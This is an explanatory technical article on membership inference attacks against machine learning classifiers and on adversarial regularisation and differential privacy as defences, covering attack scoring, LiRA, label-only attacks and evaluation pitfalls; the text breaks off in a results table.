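# Adversarial regularisation and differential privacy as defences against membership inference

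## What membership inference reveals and what a defence tries to change

Membership inference is a privacy attack on a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has a record, such as one person's blood results, and tries to work out whether the developers trained the model on it. Records used in training are called members, and all others are called non-members. Hospitals and companies often let outsiders use a model while keeping its training data private, but the model's behaviour can reveal some of that private information. Adversarial regularisation and differentially private training are two ways to train a model so that it leaks less.

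*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work for a cancer patient. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so anyone who learns that a particular person is in that data also learns the diagnosis. The paper contrasts this with a model trained on the general population, where membership may be harmless.

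A model can also reveal something about a person without leaking membership. If it learns that certain blood values go with a disease, it exposes everyone with those values, including people who never gave their data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presents the first membership attack on classifiers that needs only their predictions. It sets aside inferences like the disease example because nobody can prevent them and still have a useful model. It focuses on what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about everyone else, which is what the defences try to reduce.

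Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that membership inference is much of a threat. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, they point out that an attacker can be certain of a person's hidden attribute only if the training data cover the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the data cover everyone, everyone is a member and there is nothing left to infer. This seems a good argument about datasets in which patients have different diagnoses. It is weaker for the immunotherapy model, where all the members share the one sensitive fact, a case that Jebreel and colleagues themselves list as a possible privacy violation. Even there, the attacker must know enough of the record to be sure whose it is. Knolle and colleagues tested this on emergency-department records by giving the attacker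 only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack generally got weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed.

### Why members stand out

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and a record's label is its correct class. For each input, the classifier returns a prediction vector, which lists one probability per class. These probabilities add up to 1. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. A $p$ close to 1 means a loss close to 0.

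Developers usually train a classifier by stochastic gradient descent. They take a small batch of training records, calculate how a slight change to each of the model's parameters would alter the loss on that batch, move the parameters in the direction that lowers it, and repeat with another batch, often many thousands of times. This lowers the loss on members. The loss on other records also falls to the extent that the same patterns hold for them, but usually not as far.

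Suppose the immunotherapy classifier has three classes, and two patients' tumours both shrank. These numbers are invented:

| Patient | Shrinks | Stays stable | Grows | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Non-member | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The classifier is right about both patients, but its loss is about eleven times as high on the non-member. An attacker can exploit this difference without knowing the label, by looking at the largest probability or at how spread out the probabilities are. This matters here because the label is how the tumour responded, and anyone who knew that would already know the patient had cancer. Real differences are often smaller, and many non-members are easy cases that also get a 0.97, so one confident prediction is weak evidence of membership.

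The overfitting gap is a classifier's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on unseen data. Shokri and colleagues saw early on that attacks tend to do better when the gap is large. They used Google's prediction service to train classifiers on shopping records, which they had sorted into anything from 2 to 100 classes. With 2 classes the classifier scored 99.9% on its training data and 98.4% on unseen data, and when the attack called a record a member it was right 50.5% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. With 100 classes, accuracy on unseen data dropped to 65.9% and the attack was right 93.5% of the time. (The comparison isn't a clean one, because a longer prediction vector also gives the attacker more to work with.)

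They also found that the gap alone does not determine how much a model leaks. A classifier from Amazon's service had a gap of almost 50 points, against 34 for the Google classifier on the same data, but the Google one leaked more. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) analysed the link mathematically and showed that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Their proof that it isn't necessary uses a training algorithm deliberately designed to leak this information. Its models generalise almost as well as normally trained ones but still reveal exactly who is in the training data.

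### A small gap does not make every record safe

Recent experiments show that narrowing the gap can greatly reduce leakage. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked more than 1,000 image classifiers that shared one architecture and were as alike as possible in their training data. Leakage rose with the gap. Their plainest classifier had a gap of 23 points, and the attack identified 19.56% of its members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. When they trained on randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of the images, the gap fell to 6 points and the attack identified only 0.18% of members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, report that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken one of the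 strongest known attacks.

Still, among the classifiers of Rahmani and colleagues that had the same accuracy gap, the attack's success varied by up to a factor of ten. One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how confident a classifier is. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on members and 0.60 on non-members, it is right every time on both and its gap is zero, yet an attacker could easily tell the two groups apart. Jebreel and Sánchez warn that a small accuracy gap can hide a large difference in loss.

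The accuracy gap is also an average, and leakage is concentrated in a minority of records. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, compared how losses are distributed among members and non-members of image classifiers. Most records in both groups have a low loss. The high losses belong mainly to non-members, because training has lowered the losses of difficult members to around those of easy ones. Strong attacks find these difficult members. For example, a classifier might give the correct class of a patient with odd blood values a probability of 0.15 if it had never trained on the record, and 0.90 if it had. The 0.90 looks unremarkable until the attacker compares it with the 0.15. For a typical patient the two figures might be 0.96 and 0.97, which leaves hardly anything to detect. Across ten architectures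 and four datasets, the accuracy gap accounted for 68% of the variation in how much the image classifiers leaked, while a statistic built on the high-loss non-members accounted for 94%.

In the same study, by contrast, the losses of members and non-members overlapped almost entirely in five versions of the language model GPT-2. Dodd and colleagues attributed this partly to repetition. If much of a passage also appears elsewhere in the training text, adding the passage itself changes little.

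For linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, it is possible to write down what makes a record vulnerable. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, calculated how much higher a record's loss would be, on average, if the developers had left it out. To a first approximation the difference is

$$\frac{2\,e^2\,h}{n-d}$$

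where $n$ is the number of training records and $d$ the number of features in each. The quantity $h$ measures how unusual the record's features are, and $e$ is the distance between its outcome and the true trend. Since $e^2$ and $h$ multiply, the most exposed records are both unusual and hard to predict. A strange record that sits right on the trend gives away little. Doubling the amount of data roughly halves the exposure of any one record, as long as $n$ is much larger than $d$. Deep networks have no such exact formula, but a score that Dorseuil and colleagues derived from the same idea picked out the records most at risk better than simpler measures such as the loss.

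Experiments on image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) tuned a classifier until it reached 91.78% accuracy on unseen images, and simple attacks on it still had an AUC of 56%. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The images most at risk were unusual ones, such as a cat behind a red net. However, the classifier's accuracy on its training data was 99.85%, about 8 points higher than on unseen images, so it was arguably still somewhat overfitted.

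The medical evidence is harder to dismiss. For each of seven clinical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, taking explicit steps against overfitting. They then compared the models' confidence on each record with and without that record in training. The attack did little better than chance across all records, but it was close to perfect for a small group of patients. Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin images, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more under the smallest network in that comparison, but one in ten did under a much larger and more accurate network. Risk also differed between groups. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed records more than twice as often as expected from their share of the dataset.

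An older paper, *SoK* (Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos, 2023), concluded that classifiers which generalise well are fairly robust to membership inference. But it measured attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, which barely changes if a handful of people are fully exposed and everyone else is safe. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A small generalisation gap is good evidence that most members are hard to identify, but poor evidence that any particular member is.

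Deleting the exposed records and retraining often exposes new records instead, according to Dorseuil and colleagues, who reject this approach. Khalil and colleagues suggest it as one option.

### What the attacker can see

A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions, like an ordinary user of an online service who uploads a chest X-ray and gets back a 78% chance of pneumonia. Some black-box attackers are more restricted and see only the predicted class, without any probabilities. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters and intermediate calculations, like anyone who downloads a model its developers have published.

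Hiding a classifier's probabilities only partly protects against membership inference. When Shokri and colleagues reduced the output to the single most likely class, their attack's accuracy on the shopping data fell from 92% to 66%, still well above guessing. The attack can use differences in how the classifier mislabels members and non-members.

Access to the parameters, however, seems to help an attacker surprisingly little. Jebreel and Sánchez, summarising earlier comparisons, describe the advantage of white-box attacks as marginal, because the final loss on a record is the best single clue to its membership and a black-box attacker who knows the label can already calculate it. Knolle and colleagues regard access to the parameters as a larger threat, but they group it with the ability to watch training or alter the model's design, and they tested none of these. For a finished classifier,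 black-box results are probably a reasonable but imperfect guide to what a white-box attacker could do.

### What the two defences aim at

Adversarial regularisation tries to reduce the difference shown in the table of invented predictions. In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) aimed to train a classifier whose predictions on members look just like its predictions on other records from the same population. A classifier that returned the same vector for every input would leak nothing, but it would be useless. They therefore also train for accuracy, and add a penalty that grows with the success of a simulated attacker who sees the predictions.

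Differential privacy acts earlier, by limiting how much any one record can influence the training process as a whole. Developers would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model if they had left the record out. If a patient's record hardly influences the parameters, an attacker can find hardly any trace of it, in the predictions or anywhere else. Yeom and colleagues proved that differential privacy caps the advantage of every membership attacker, and that the cap depends only on how strictly the developers limit each record's influence.

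The two aims differ in scope. Adversarial regularisation protects one existing training set against attacks that use the model's predictions. Differential privacy holds for any training set and any attack on the finished model, including attacks not yet invented. Nasr and colleagues presented the narrower aim as an advantage. They argued that differentially private training can greatly reduce accuracy because it has to cover every possible dataset and output, and because preserving accuracy is not one of its goals.

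The narrower aim looks less attractive because the risk falls unevenly. The penalty in adversarial regularisation is an average over training records, so a few very exposed patients may not raise it much. Differential privacy bounds the influence of each record, however unusual, but the protection can be weaker for a person with several records. Knolle and colleagues found that stricter settings lowered the risk to patients, as expected, but at their strictest setting the attack on some patients succeeded more often than the guarantee for a single record allows. Many patients had contributed several records, and the guarantee covered each record separately.

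## Measuring how much a model leaks

Developers can measure leakage by attacking their own model. Unlike a real attacker, they know which records are members, so they can check every guess. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. One player trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over a random member or a fresh record from the same population. The other player queries the model and guesses whether the record was a member.

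The same test belongs before and after any defence:

1. Keep some records out of training, to serve as non-members.
2. Attack the undefended model, and count how many members the attack identifies and how many non-members it wrongly accuses.
3. Apply the defence and retrain.
4. Rebuild the attack on the assumption that the attacker knows about the defence, and run it again.
5. Compare the result with an undefended model of the same accuracy.

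The hard part is choosing the attack and the score. Poor choices have made several defences look much better than they were.

### Scoring an attack

An attack gives each record a score and labels the record a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

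Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%. AUC summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. The third measure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, where random guessing would identify 0.1% of members.

Carlini and colleagues argue for the third measure. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes some people and the second is useless. AUC has a related problem, since more than half of it comes from thresholds at which the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members.

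Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then used the simplest loss attack, which labels every record with a loss below some fixed value as a member. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. The attack could therefore identify non-members with confidence, but not members, and its true positive rate was zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

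### What an accusation is worth

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if members are rare. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 4% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 people:

| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members accused | 200 | 4 |
| Non-members | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Non-members accused | 5 | about 10 |
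| Share of accusations that are right | 98% | 29% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, the share of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This share is called precision. It depends on what the attacker knew beforehand as well as on the model. Someone who tries every adult in a city against a hospital's cancer model faces a tiny $\pi$. Someone who already knows that a neighbour was treated at that hospital starts from a much higher one.

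### Thresholds set for each class

The crudest attack calls a record a member if the classifier classifies it correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack, because its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. With a gap of 20 percentage points, the attack is right 60% of the time, a baseline that any serious attack should beat.

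Song and Mittal, in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, set a threshold on the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The attacker trains a shadow model to imitate the target, using data whose membership the attacker knows. For each class, the attacker finds the threshold that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members, then applies it to the target. The thresholds are set separately because a classifier may be naturally more confident about some classes than others. Separate thresholds raised the attacks' accuracy by 1 to 4 points on a classifier that predicts hospital patients' main procedure.

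The attacker can also use the whole prediction vector. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, but it ignores the label, so a classifier that is certain and wrong gets the same zero as one that is certain and right. Song and Mittal's modified entropy corrects this:

$$-(1-p_y)\ln p_y-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\ln(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and the other $p_i$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones. The result is zero when the model puts all its probability on the correct class and infinite when it puts it all on a single wrong one. It is about 0.001 for the invented immunotherapy patient who is a member and 0.15 for the one who is not.

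In practice, modified entropy did about as well as the plain confidence threshold. On the undefended hospital classifier, both reached nearly 68% accuracy, against 63% for a neural network that earlier researchers had trained to spot members. The threshold attacks also take little compute, since one shadow model is enough. Their weakness is that they treat all records in a class as equally difficult.

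### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, judges each record against its own history. It works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models by the target's recipe, each on a random half of a pool of similar data, so that about half of them include the record in question.
2. Note the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives the record's correct class, and convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
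3. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Query the target, convert its probability in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. Call the record a member if this ratio passes a threshold.

The conversion in step 2 is there because raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a bell curve fits badly.

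For the patient with odd blood values, the correct class gets a probability of 0.15 without the record in training and 0.90 with it, or −1.7 and 2.2 on the new scale. If the values spread around each centre with a standard deviation of 1, a probability of 0.85 from the target model, or 1.7 on the new scale, is about 370 times as likely if the patient is a member as if they are not. For the typical patient, whose two probabilities were 0.96 and 0.97, a probability of 0.97 from the target gives a ratio of only 1.05.

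When Carlini and colleagues ran older attacks and LiRA on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy hardly separated them:

| Attack | Accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Modified entropy, per class | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest accuracy because it makes no confident guesses about ordinary images, but it identifies far more members than the first two attacks.

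LiRA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for these results, and found that the attack weakened quickly with fewer than 64. One set of shadow models works for every record in the pool, but a real attacker who gets a new target record has to train again with that record included. An offline version needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the record. It measures how surprising the target's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. Its true positive rate was at most a fifth lower in their tests.

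The attacker does not need to know everything about the target model. Shadow models trained on separate data from the same population worked just as well, and guessing the wrong architecture within a similar family weakened the attack only slightly. Using data from a different population did weaken it. These limits matter little to developers testing their own model, because they have the right data and know the exact training procedure.

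### Attacks that need only the label

Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only the predicted class can still estimate the model's confidence by altering the input until the prediction changes. Changing the prediction tends to take a larger alteration if the model trained on that record.

Their strongest single attack measures the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It starts from some input that the classifier puts in a different class, moves along the boundary towards the original record, and takes the shortest distance it finds. If the distance passes a threshold tuned on a shadow model, the attacker calls the record a member. A record that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero. A simpler version adds random noise many times and counts how often the answer survives. (For images, the attacker can also try shifted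 or rotated copies.)

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the boundary attack reached 88.0% accuracy, against 88.1% for an attack that saw the full prediction vector. It took about 2,500 queries per record, or around 25 cents at the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote. But the gap attack alone scored 83.5%, which implies an overfitting gap of 67 points, so these classifiers were unusually easy targets. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks tend to identify few members at a low false positive rate.

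These attacks are most useful for exposing defences that hide the evidence without removing it. MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to the prediction vector but never changes the predicted class. On the hospital data, it cut an ordinary confidence attack from 84% accuracy to 50%, which looks like perfect protection, but the noise attack, which doesn't use the probabilities, scored 80.3% with or without it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this confidence masking, and they found it in adversarial regularisation too. They suggest that a defence is probably masking if a confidence attack does much worse than the gap attack.

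### The most exposed records

A true positive rate at a low false positive rate is still an average over members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that it therefore doesn't measure what an individual wants to know, which is whether the model leaks their own record.

They illustrate this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. But across a dataset of $|D|$ records, any attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most $1/|D|$. With 50,000 records that is 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes the standard test, and adding more records makes it look safer.

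To see how far real models have this problem, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images. They set aside 64 as LiRA's shadow models and attacked the rest. Under the usual scoring, which pools all images, LiRA identified about 4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. They then scored each image separately, setting its threshold so that LiRA wrongly labelled it a member in at most 0.1% of the classifiers trained without it. LiRA identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the classifiers trained on it.

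Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models to check a defence, so they also propose a test that needs far fewer. It uses canaries, which are records planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed real ones. They give each of 500 images a random wrong label and train 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that the target never trained on, which is enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% (16 false positives).

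Wrong labels work well because a classifier is unlikely to label a picture of a cat as a ship unless it has memorised that picture. Random labels also keep the canaries independent. If the developers planted hundreds of photographs of boats on land instead, the classifier would learn that boats can be on land, and no single photograph would stand out. On undefended classifiers, LiRA's success on the canaries closely matched its success on the most exposed real image. Its success on the 500 most exposed real images was only 63%, because exposure drops steeply after the first few.

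Mislabelled canaries resemble some of the real data in CIFAR-10, where the most exposed real images included people labelled "truck" and oddities such as an aeroplane without wings. A hospital with carefully checked records might have nothing so extreme, in which case these canaries would overstate the risk to its patients.

Aerni and colleagues also insist on adapting both the attack and the canaries to the defence. One defence they tested, HAMP, replaces the classifier's probabilities with random ones in the same order. LiRA identified only 2.1% of ordinary members at a 0.1% false positive rate, but a simple label-only attack identified almost three times as many. Another, SELENA, trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model using, for each record, only the predictions of models that were not trained on it. Mislabelled canaries gave a true positive rate of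 13.8%. When the researchers planted a second copy of each canary's image with the correct label, the rate rose to 52.7%, because the wrong label could leak through predictions on the copy. CIFAR-10 already contains a few near-duplicates of this kind.

The last step of their protocol compares each defence with differentially private training tuned to similar accuracy. At that accuracy, differentially private training leaked less than every other defence they tested.

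### LiRA under realistic assumptions

By contrast, Jebreel and Sánchez argue in their 2026 re-examination of LiRA that the usual tests exaggerate the danger, because the target models are too confident on their training data and the attacker gets help that no outsider would have.

They tested LiRA with 256 shadow models on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and shopping records. They compared ordinary training with stronger measures against overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and more varied alterations of the images. For the image datasets they also tried transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large public dataset. They set the attack's threshold using only shadow models, whereas most studies tune it on the target's own members and non-members. They calculated precision assuming that only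 10% or 1% of candidates are members.

For CIFAR-10 the results at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1% were:

| Training | Accuracy on unseen images | Members identified | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 10.3% | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 73% | 22% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 37% | 5% |

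(The share of members identified uses the usual threshold tuned on the target, and the precision figures use the shadow models' threshold.)

The classifiers became more accurate and leaked less. However, the result in the last row also involves a different architecture and depends on having suitable public data to start from.

The borrowed threshold matters most when the attacker wants to be very sure. On the less overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers, a threshold set to flag 0.001% of non-members flagged 0.033% on average, with wide variation between classifiers. Tuning the threshold on the target hides this problem, because 0.001% of about 25,000 non-members is less than one. No errors are allowed, so the measured precision is automatically 100%.

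Jebreel and Sánchez then repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. At the strict threshold, LiRA identified 4,833 images in at least one repeat but only 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between repeats. Most images that dropped out of the top 1% in one repeat stayed close to it. The researchers conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at definitively identifying exposed ones.

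Jebreel and Sánchez ask how far an outsider attacking a well-trained model could trust a claim that someone picked from a large population was in the training data, whereas Aerni and colleagues ask whether the person most at risk is safe. A population rate of 0.5% doesn't answer the second question, since it could mean a slight risk for everyone or near-certain exposure for one member in 200. The 99.9% figure, however, used a threshold drawn from thousands of classifiers trained without that image, and no real attacker would have those classifiers.

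In their re-examination, Jebreel and Sánchez counted the images that LiRA correctly identified as training data in at least half of the 128 models trained on them and never misidentified in the 128 models trained without them. About 400 images met this standard in at least one of the 12 repeats, but none met it in all 12. So some records were still badly exposed, though which ones depended partly on chance. Jebreel and Sánchez caution that this variation between training runs does not mean a given model is safe. They also tested only small and medium-sized classifiers, and warn that scarce data can bring the leakage back. The few badly exposed patients in Knolle and colleagues' clinical data are another reason to keep the worst-case test even when average leakage looks low.

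### Signs of a bad evaluation

An evaluation that reports only accuracy or AUC can be misleading, because an attack that scores higher on these measures may identify fewer members at a low false positive rate. On Jebreel and Sánchez's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, a single confidence threshold had an AUC of 60%, against 56% for the offline version of LiRA. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold identified 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

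An evaluation can understate how much a model leaks if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. MemGuard's developers reported that attacks on their defended hospital classifier were right 50.3% of the time. Four of their six attacks ignored the defence, and the other two assumed that the attacker knew MemGuard added noise but not how it generated the noise. Song and Mittal reached 74.2% on the same task by checking only whether the classifier's prediction was correct. MemGuard cannot affect this attack because it doesn't change the predicted class. Song and Mittal recommend training the shadow models with the defence switched on, so that the attack adapts to it.

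The third is the lack of an early-stopping baseline. Early stopping means ending training before the classifier has fitted its members so closely. It usually lowers accuracy a little and reduces leakage, and it takes no extra work. A defence that also lowers accuracy should therefore protect members better than an undefended classifier stopped at the same accuracy. When Song and Mittal made this comparison, adversarial regularisation did no better than early stopping.

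## Training with adversarial regularisation

Adversarial regularisation trains a classifier alongside a simulated attacker and adds a penalty to the classifier's loss that grows with the attacker's success. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a min-max game, because the attacker's training maximises a quantity that the classifier's training minimises.

The classifier $f$ turns a record's features $x$ into a prediction vector $f(x)$. The attacker $h(x,y,f(x))$ takes the record, its label $y$ and the prediction vector, and returns a probability that the record is a member. It learns to do this from members in the training set $D$ and non-members in a reference set $D'$, whose records come from the same population but are not used to train the classifier.

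The attacker's gain measures how well it does:

$$G(f,h)=\frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{D}\ln h+\frac{1}{2|D'|}\sum_{D'}\ln(1-h)$$

The first sum runs over members, where $h$ should be high, and the second over reference records, where it should be low. An attacker that is always right and always certain has a gain of 0. One that answers 0.5 to everything has a gain of $-\ln 2$, or about −0.69. The developers then look for the classifier that solves

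$$\min_f\Big(L_D(f)+\lambda\max_h G(f,h)\Big)$$

where $L_D(f)$ is the average loss on the training set and $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts against fitting the labels. Developers often add a penalty to the loss to reduce overfitting, which they call regularisation. In this case the penalty is the gain of the best attacker.

### One round of training

Solving the problem exactly would mean training a new attacker after every small change to the classifier. Nasr and colleagues alternate between the two models instead:

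1. Draw a small batch of members and an equally large batch of reference records.
2. Get the classifier's predictions on both, and adjust the attacker's parameters to raise its gain.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 a total of $k$ times.
4. Draw a fresh batch of members, and adjust the classifier's parameters to lower the average of $\text{loss}+\lambda\ln h$ over that batch.
5. Return to step 1, and continue until training ends.

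Step 4 adjusts the classifier using only members' records. It leaves out the reference records' part of the gain, although that part also depends on the classifier. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) make the same choice for a later defence in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*. They explain that if the classifier were also adjusted on the reference records, it could overfit to them, and they would no longer be a good stand-in for people the classifier has never seen.

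Suppose $\lambda$ is 3 and the batch in step 4 includes a patient whose tumour shrank. The immunotherapy classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and the attacker is 90% sure that the patient is a member. Suppose also that the attacker would be completely unsure if the classifier's confidence were only 0.5:

| | Confident | Less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.95 | 0.50 |
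| Loss | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Attacker's $h$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, $3\ln h$ | −0.32 | −2.08 |
| Total | −0.26 | −1.39 |

Becoming less confident adds 0.64 to the classifier's loss but takes 1.76 off the penalty, so the total falls and training pushes the classifier in that direction, though a single update covers only a small part of the distance. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty would fall by only 0.59, and staying confident would give the lower total. Strictly, the ½ in the gain should halve the penalty in step 4, but the published algorithm leaves it out. With the ½ included, the penalty at $\lambda=3$ would fall by 0.88, which is still more than the 0.64 added to the loss.

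The less confident prediction can still be right. If the classifier gives 0.5 to "shrinks", 0.3 to "stays stable" and 0.2 to "grows", its answer is still "shrinks". The method can therefore make members harder to spot without losing much accuracy.

The penalty in step 4 keeps falling as $h$ approaches zero, so the step can push $h$ below 0.5. The attacker's next updates prevent this from going too far. If members started to get unusually low-confidence predictions, the attacker would learn to treat low confidence as a sign of membership, and the penalty would then push the classifier toward more confident predictions on members.

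### The equilibrium argument

Nasr and colleagues argue that this process ends with an attacker that can only guess. The argument starts with the best possible attacker against a fixed classifier. Take one particular prediction vector, and let $p$ be how often the classifier produces it for members and $p'$ how often it produces it for non-members. The attacker's best answer for that vector is the $h$ that maximises

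$$p\ln h+p'\ln(1-h)$$

The slope of this expression is $\frac{p}{h}-\frac{p'}{1-h}$, which is zero when

$$h=\frac{p}{p+p'}$$

If a prediction is three times as common among members as among non-members, the best attacker gives it 0.75. Putting this $h$ back into the gain gives

$$\max_h G=-\ln 2+\text{JS}(p,p')$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The penalty is therefore smallest when members and non-members get exactly the same mix of predictions, and at that point $h$ is 0.5 everywhere.

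The mathematics comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets*, in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce fake data, such as pictures of faces, and a second network to tell the fakes from real data. They proved that under certain conditions the fakes end up with the same distribution as the real data, so the second network can only guess. Nasr and colleagues apply this proof to predictions on members and non-members, and conclude that their method guarantees privacy against the strongest attack.

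Real training does not meet the conditions that Goodfellow and colleagues assume, which are that both networks have enough capacity and that the second one reaches its best response at every step. They acknowledge that real networks lack such guarantees. A review, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), adds that the proof does not estimate how much capacity is enough, and that nobody can train the second network to convergence at every step in finite time. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) reports two further problems, which Arora and colleagues raised in 2017. The first is that with finite capacity there may be no equilibrium of the required kind, so training may never settle. The second is that matching the distribution of a sample does not guarantee a match with the population it came from. This matters for adversarial regularisation, which has only the samples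 $D$ and $D'$ to work with.

The analogy with fake data is also inexact in two ways. Real data stay fixed while the first network trains, but in adversarial regularisation both distributions come from the same classifier, so every update can change both. The classifier also has to fit its labels. Nasr and colleagues exclude this effect by comparing only classifiers with the same loss, but the actual objective trades loss against privacy. When $p$ and $p'$ are nearly equal, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between them, while the loss can fall in direct proportion to it. A small enough difference can therefore lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty, so for any finite $\lambda$, even perfect training would generally leave $p$ and $p'$ slightly different.

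A classifier can be very close to the equilibrium and still expose an individual, because the equilibrium argument compares members and non-members as groups and puts no limit on the risk to any one member. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has odd blood values, and the classifier gives that patient's correct class a probability of 0.90 if the record was in the training data and 0.15 if it wasn't. Everyone else gets the same prediction either way. The distributions for members and non-members then differ on only 0.1% of records, so an attacker who looks only at labels and prediction vectors can be right at most 50.05% of the time. An attacker who knows that patient would get 0.15 without being in the training data could tell with near certainty whether the record was used.

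### The original results

Nasr and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, Purchase100 and Texas100. Purchase100 contains shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, and Texas100 contains hospital records sorted into 100 types of patient. For CIFAR-100 they used two network designs, AlexNet and DenseNet. The attacker in their tests already knew a quarter of the members of the Purchase100 training set and half of the members of the other two, and had to identify the rest.

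| Classifier | Defence | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen data | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | No | 100% | 80.1% | 67.6% |
| | Yes | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.6% |
| Texas100 | No | 81.6% | 51.9% | 63% |
| | Yes | 55% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | No | 99% | 44.7% | 53.2% |
| | Yes | 66.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | No | 100% | 70.6% | 54.5% |
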